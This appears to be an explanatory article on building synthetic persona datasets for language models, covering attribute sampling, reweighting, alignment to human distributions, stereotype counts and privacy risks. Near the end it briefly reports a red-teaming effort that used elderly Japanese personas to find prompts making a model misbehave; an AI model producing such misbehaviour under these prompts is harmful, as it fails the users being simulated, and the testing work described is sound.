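A probabilistic graphical model splits one huge table of attribute combinations into smaller tables that statisticians can fill. A simplified version for the United States would be

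p(age, sex, place) × p(education | age, sex, place) × p(occupation | education, age, sex)

The last factor leaves out place, so it assumes that people with the same education, age and sex are equally likely to have a given job whatever their postcode. A mining town and a hospital district with the same ages, sexes and schooling would therefore get the same mix of jobs. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025) gives this as an example of an assumption that limited data made necessary.

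The method reproduces the makeup of a population well. By contrast, a language model working alone failed to reproduce even the age distribution of Americans, according to *NeMo Data Designer*. Bae found that the split between men and women in the Korean dataset was almost exact. But attributes that aren't closely fitted to population data can still be inaccurate. For example, the share of unmarried Koreans was 9.3 points too low.

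Associations between attributes are less reliable. NVIDIA's description of the American data implies that sex influences occupation, yet the share of women was also wrong in jobs other than construction labour. Bae found that it was 18.5 percentage points too high among software developers and 26 points too low among customer service representatives. A builder therefore has to check the finished records, even for associations that the documentation mentions.

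The design also leaves out some groups. The American dataset contains only adults. It records sex but not gender, because the Census Bureau has no comprehensive figures on gender. The dataset's published fields don't include ethnicity either. The language model writes each person's cultural background from a profile that includes their name and home town, so it may be guessing ethnicity from the name.

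Auditors also need to check what a dataset's stated size counts. The six million personas in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) describe one million invented people, with six personas for each, so an audit of who appears in the dataset has a sample size of one million.

The language model still determines how each persona is portrayed. NVIDIA instructs it in one prompt to "avoid stereotypes while acknowledging cultural influences", and in a second never to mention cultural heritage directly but to convey it through practices and traditions. If the sampler made Liza head of intensive care, the model could follow both prompts and still give her a large family and a talent for cooking Filipino food. No published audit seems to have counted marked words in the collection.

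The personality scores might help because they don't depend on the person's group, so Liza would be as likely as Joan to be disagreeable. But some of that variety seems to get lost later. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) had a model answer a personality test as 100 Nemotron personas. The answers covered only 51.5% of the range found among real people. Either the descriptions or the answering model had toned down the sampled traits.

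### Tag-first generation

*Tag-First* (Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) measures what a language model adds when it turns a list of attributes into a persona description. The tool is meant for testing AI systems for bias, so it doesn't try to match a real population. The user lists the attributes and the probability of each value, and the program draws a set of tags. One published set describes a conservative 22-year-old Hispanic woman who was born in Spain, lives in Africa, works as a research assistant and likes sailing. The language model then writes a description from the tags alone.

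The team generated 1,000 personas with a balanced gender tag and counted the adjectives in the descriptions. The table lists some of the 50 most common adjectives. The last column compares each word's share of all uses of those 50.

| Adjective | Uses for men | Uses for women | Women's share relative to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| resilient | 45 | 110 | 2.3 |
| dynamic | 151 | 297 | 1.8 |
| strong | 114 | 167 | 1.3 |
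| vibrant | 295 | 396 | 1.2 |
| physical | 109 | 92 | 0.8 |
| financial | 75 | 46 | 0.6 |

Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues understate the differences by calling them marginal. They note that no adjective's share differs by more than about two percentage points, but a word that makes up 1% of the total can't differ by many points. The log-odds measure used for marked words, with both sets of counts pooled as the background, identifies "dynamic" (z = 3.6) and "resilient" (z = 2.7) as marked for women. Only "dynamic" remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for 50 words. The evidence for the other words is weak, but the descriptions differed even though the gender tag was balanced.

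*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* found a similar pattern when the prompt set the persona's demographics. Self-descriptions of Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas tended to contain more marked words and vary less than those of personas from other ethnic groups.

The tool also gives the model back some control over which traits appear together. Before a persona is written, a language model checks its tags for contradictions and "highly improbable combinations", and the program discards any persona the model flags. The team doesn't report how many personas it discarded or which ones. *NeMo Data Designer* offers a safer way to exclude impossible people, by setting limits when traits are sampled. For example, a rule that surgeons must be over 25 excludes child surgeons without having a model judge whether a male nurse is plausible.

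Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues suggest adding tags for personality or tone, such as "analytical", and adjusting the probabilities after each count of adjectives, but they haven't tested either idea. *DeepPersona* (2025) also builds profiles in two stages and adds far more attributes, aiming for "non-stereotypical variations among individuals". It reports better attribute coverage and uniqueness than Persona Hub, but unique profiles could still share a stereotype, such as every nurse being gentle.

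### Writing from real people's posts

Another approach is to give the model text that a real person wrote. In *SYNTHIA*, Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) sampled around 3,000 users of the social network Bluesky from the roughly 650,000 who had between 100 and 1,000 English posts over two years. An open model with 27 billion parameters turned each user's public posts into a first-person life story. They compared these stories with Anthology, a collection of life stories that a 70-billion-parameter model had invented.

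Models then answered questions from two Pew surveys as these personas. The team measured the earth mover's distance, which is how far the simulated answers would have to move along the answer scale to match the real ones. Synthia and Anthology both scored 0.35 on one survey. On the other, Synthia was closer to the real answers, at 0.38 compared with 0.43 for Anthology. Two random halves of the human respondents differed by only 0.06 to 0.08, so neither collection came close to matching real opinion.

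The fairness test measured whether the simulation worked equally well for different groups. For each demographic category, the parity gap is the distance for the worst-simulated group minus the distance for the best-simulated one. Synthia had a smaller gap than Anthology in four of five categories, including gender (0.17 versus 0.22) and income (0.25 versus 0.28). These gains are modest, and they concern opinions. The team didn't count marked words or look at which jobs the personas held.

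The test is also circular, because Rahimzadeh and colleagues inferred each persona's age, gender or income by repeatedly asking a language model to answer demographic questions as that persona. If the model answers as a woman because a life story is about knitting, the personas counted as women will be the ones that fit the model's stereotypes of women. The users' own answers would have avoided this, but the team didn't have them.

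The posts don't determine the whole story either, because the model adds or distorts some of it. The team split 250 personas into separate claims and checked each against the user's posts. The posts supported 58% of the claims for users with fewer than 20 posts and 75% for users with more than 200. Still, a model judge found contradictions within only 18% of Synthia's personas, compared with 63% of Anthology's. The judge agreed with human annotators 69% of the time.

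Grounding can help with association and portrayal, because real people combine traits in ways a model wouldn't predict. It doesn't help with composition, because Bluesky's early adopters aren't a cross-section of any country and the minimum of 100 posts excludes people who mostly read. The team partly corrected this by matching personas to the survey's respondents, but matching can't add people who never joined Bluesky.

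Using real people also creates a privacy problem that sampled attributes mostly avoid. Each Synthia persona corresponds to a real person, whereas NVIDIA draws on aggregate statistics, so none of its records do. Rahimzadeh and colleagues removed names, handles and contact details, replaced user identifiers with random codes, blurred the dates of posts and limited the release to research. But they also released the network of who follows whom. In one of their tests, a classifier used only the persona texts to predict whether one user followed another, and was right 72% of the time. They present this as evidence that the personas are useful for studying networks. It also shows that the personas retain information about users' social connections, which could help someone identify them.

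### Reweighting what the model has written

A builder who already has a dataset can change its composition by weighting the personas instead of generating new ones. Each persona's weight is its group's target share divided by the group's generated share. Suppose 900 of 1,000 housekeepers are Hispanic and the target is 40%. Each Hispanic persona gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44, and each of the others gets 0.6 / 0.1 = 6.

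The shares are now right, but the dataset contains less information than its size suggests. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is 1,000² / (900 × 0.444² + 100 × 6²), or about 265, so estimates from the weighted set are only about as precise as those from 265 equally weighted personas. Any oddity among the 100 non-Hispanic housekeepers also counts six times. If the model described most of them as students with a summer job, reweighting would make that cliché a main feature of the dataset.

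The overall effective sample size can also hide a shortage in one group. In the occupational audit, weighting up the few Black personas at the median occupation would leave an effective sample size of about 2,000 out of 10,000, but all the information about Black workers would still come from about 30 personas.

Reweighting can't add a group that the model never generated. None of the five models that Amidei and colleagues tested produced a Muslim or Jewish persona. The same limit applies to missing combinations, such as senior Filipino nurses among the ten invented nurses. The builder has to generate the missing personas by specifying their attributes in advance.

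### Aligning personas with a human distribution

Weighting by group works for a few categories. For traits that vary continuously, Hu and colleagues used a related method. They first had a model summarise the posts of Reddit, Twitter and blog writers as short personas. A critic rejected about 30% of these, leaving about 160,000. They then gave the remaining personas the personality test they had used to compare the public collections, with the same human answers as the reference.

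The selection had two stages. The first computed a weight for each persona:

w(x) = r_human(x) / r_persona(x)

This is again the target share divided by the generated share, except that r is the density of people, or of personas, who answer in roughly the way x describes. The team kept the 70% of personas with the highest weights. The second stage used optimal transport, which finds the way to move one set of points onto another with the least total movement. Personas whose answers needed little movement to match the human answers were more likely to be selected for the final 5,000.

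After alignment, the average error on the personality test fell from 0.264 to 0.186, or 29%. The team had used that test to choose the personas, so three other questionnaires provide a fairer check. On those, the error fell from 0.239 to 0.226, or about 5%. The best existing public collection had an error of 0.337, so most of the advantage on new questions came from starting with real people's writing rather than from the alignment.

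Hu and colleagues didn't measure stereotypes, and one of their later steps could add some. To build a set for a particular country, they have a model rewrite the closest existing personas. One original was a married man of 25 with a good income who was saving for a house and valued work-life balance. The German version, Markus, lives in Munich, supports welfare policies, volunteers for the environment and puts collective well-being above individualism. The original mentioned none of these views. The rewritten sets did come closer to real survey answers, but Markus looks a lot like a stereotype of a German. One example can't show how often this happens.

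### Aiming for coverage instead of shares

Paglieri and colleagues argue that matching a population is the wrong aim for some purposes. If you test an app on typical users, you may miss the rare user for whom it fails. They therefore tried to generate personas that cover the full range of possible people, regardless of how common each kind of person is.

One study optimised the program that generates the personas. For a given topic, the program places each of 25 personas somewhere on two or three scales, such as attitude to risk, and a language model writes them up. Each persona then answers a questionnaire, and six measures score how widely the answers spread. A second model proposed changes to the code over 500 rounds, and the search kept the best versions. Most of the top programs ended up choosing positions with a numerical scheme that spaces them evenly across the scales, instead of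 letting the language model choose them.

On a personality test not used in the optimisation, the resulting personas covered 62.9% of the human range, compared with 54.1% for a prompt-based generator that Claude Opus 4.6 had designed for diversity. Real people who took the test under the same procedure covered about 91%. The extra variety wasn't just noise, since 98% of the generated personas stayed within the range of real answers.

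The team also had personas react to two imaginary products. For a food-delivery app, the new personas found 76.9% of all the problems that any method had found, and Nemotron's found 70.5%. One of these problems was that some older customers needed to order by landline. For an assistant that helps people move to London, the figures were 78.9% and 53.5%. Nemotron's personas probably did worse here because they were American.

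Covering the full range of the scales can break up typical combinations of attitudes, and it made the personas behave less alike. After a simulated car crash, the comparison personas were polite and cooperative even when their own car was badly damaged, while some of the new ones got angry. But the scales measure attitudes and preferences, so a program could cover them fully and still make every nurse a woman.

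### Review by the people portrayed

Members of a group can judge which marked words are fair and notice things a count would miss, such as a phrase only outsiders use. *NeMo Data Designer* says Nemotron-Personas uses "regional review", but doesn't describe who the reviewers were or what they changed. Wu and colleagues interviewed caregivers and professionals, but not people with Down syndrome. Bae, a Korean researcher, recommends that local experts audit the datasets for other countries.

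No published study seems to have had members of a group revise a persona dataset and then measured whether its stereotypes decreased. Such a test wouldn't be hard to design. For example, Filipino nurses could read personas of Filipino nurses and mark what recurs too often. They would read 50 at a time, since a single persona reveals little. The builder would then change the prompts, generate a new set, and ask different nurses to compare the two sets without knowing which was which. Reviewers will sometimes disagree, and a handful of them can't speak for a whole group. Counting is also still necessary, because nobody can judge the make-up of a million records by reading them.

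### Choosing the target

All these methods except review need a target, and builders disagree about what it should be. NVIDIA and Hu et al. aim to match a population. This is the obvious choice for a simulated survey, where the answers are meant to represent that population. But it copies existing inequalities and produces few personas from small groups. A group that makes up 1% of the population gets ten personas in a set of 1,000.

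Ten people from a group are too few for testing a system. If a chatbot fails 20% of the people in a group, a test with ten of them has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. With 250, it is about 5 points. Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues therefore let the user set each group's share, and a balanced set tests every group with equal precision. Doan and colleagues made a milder change by capping the number of profiles in each cell of their collection. The cap and the removal of near-duplicates together cut only about 2% of the profiles that had passed their quality check.

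Some uses call for personas from one group rather than a representative sample. *NeMo Data Designer* describes how the company APTO used personas of elderly Japanese people to look for prompts that would make a model misbehave. After safety training, the success rate of 100 such attacks fell from 6% to 0%. If the personas had been representative of Japan's population, most of the attempts would not have tested how the model responds to elderly users.

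Builders can partly avoid the dispute over composition by generating balanced groups, storing each persona's attributes, and letting users apply the weights that suit their purpose. For example, a set of 500 Hispanic and 500 other housekeepers can be reweighted to 40% Hispanic with an effective sample size of about 960, compared with 265 for the set that started at 90% Hispanic. Reweighting works only if the attributes are recorded, which is a good reason to draw them before writing each persona.

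Whether an association belongs in the dataset also depends on the use. If a hospital passes over Filipino nurses for promotion, a simulated survey about careers there should include the gap, but a chatbot that gives career advice shouldn't learn it as a fact about who becomes a head nurse. Weighting personas by origin and position can produce either version, provided that the dataset contains enough senior Filipino nurses. Weighting can't change how those nurses are described, and neither use justifies describing them all as gentle.
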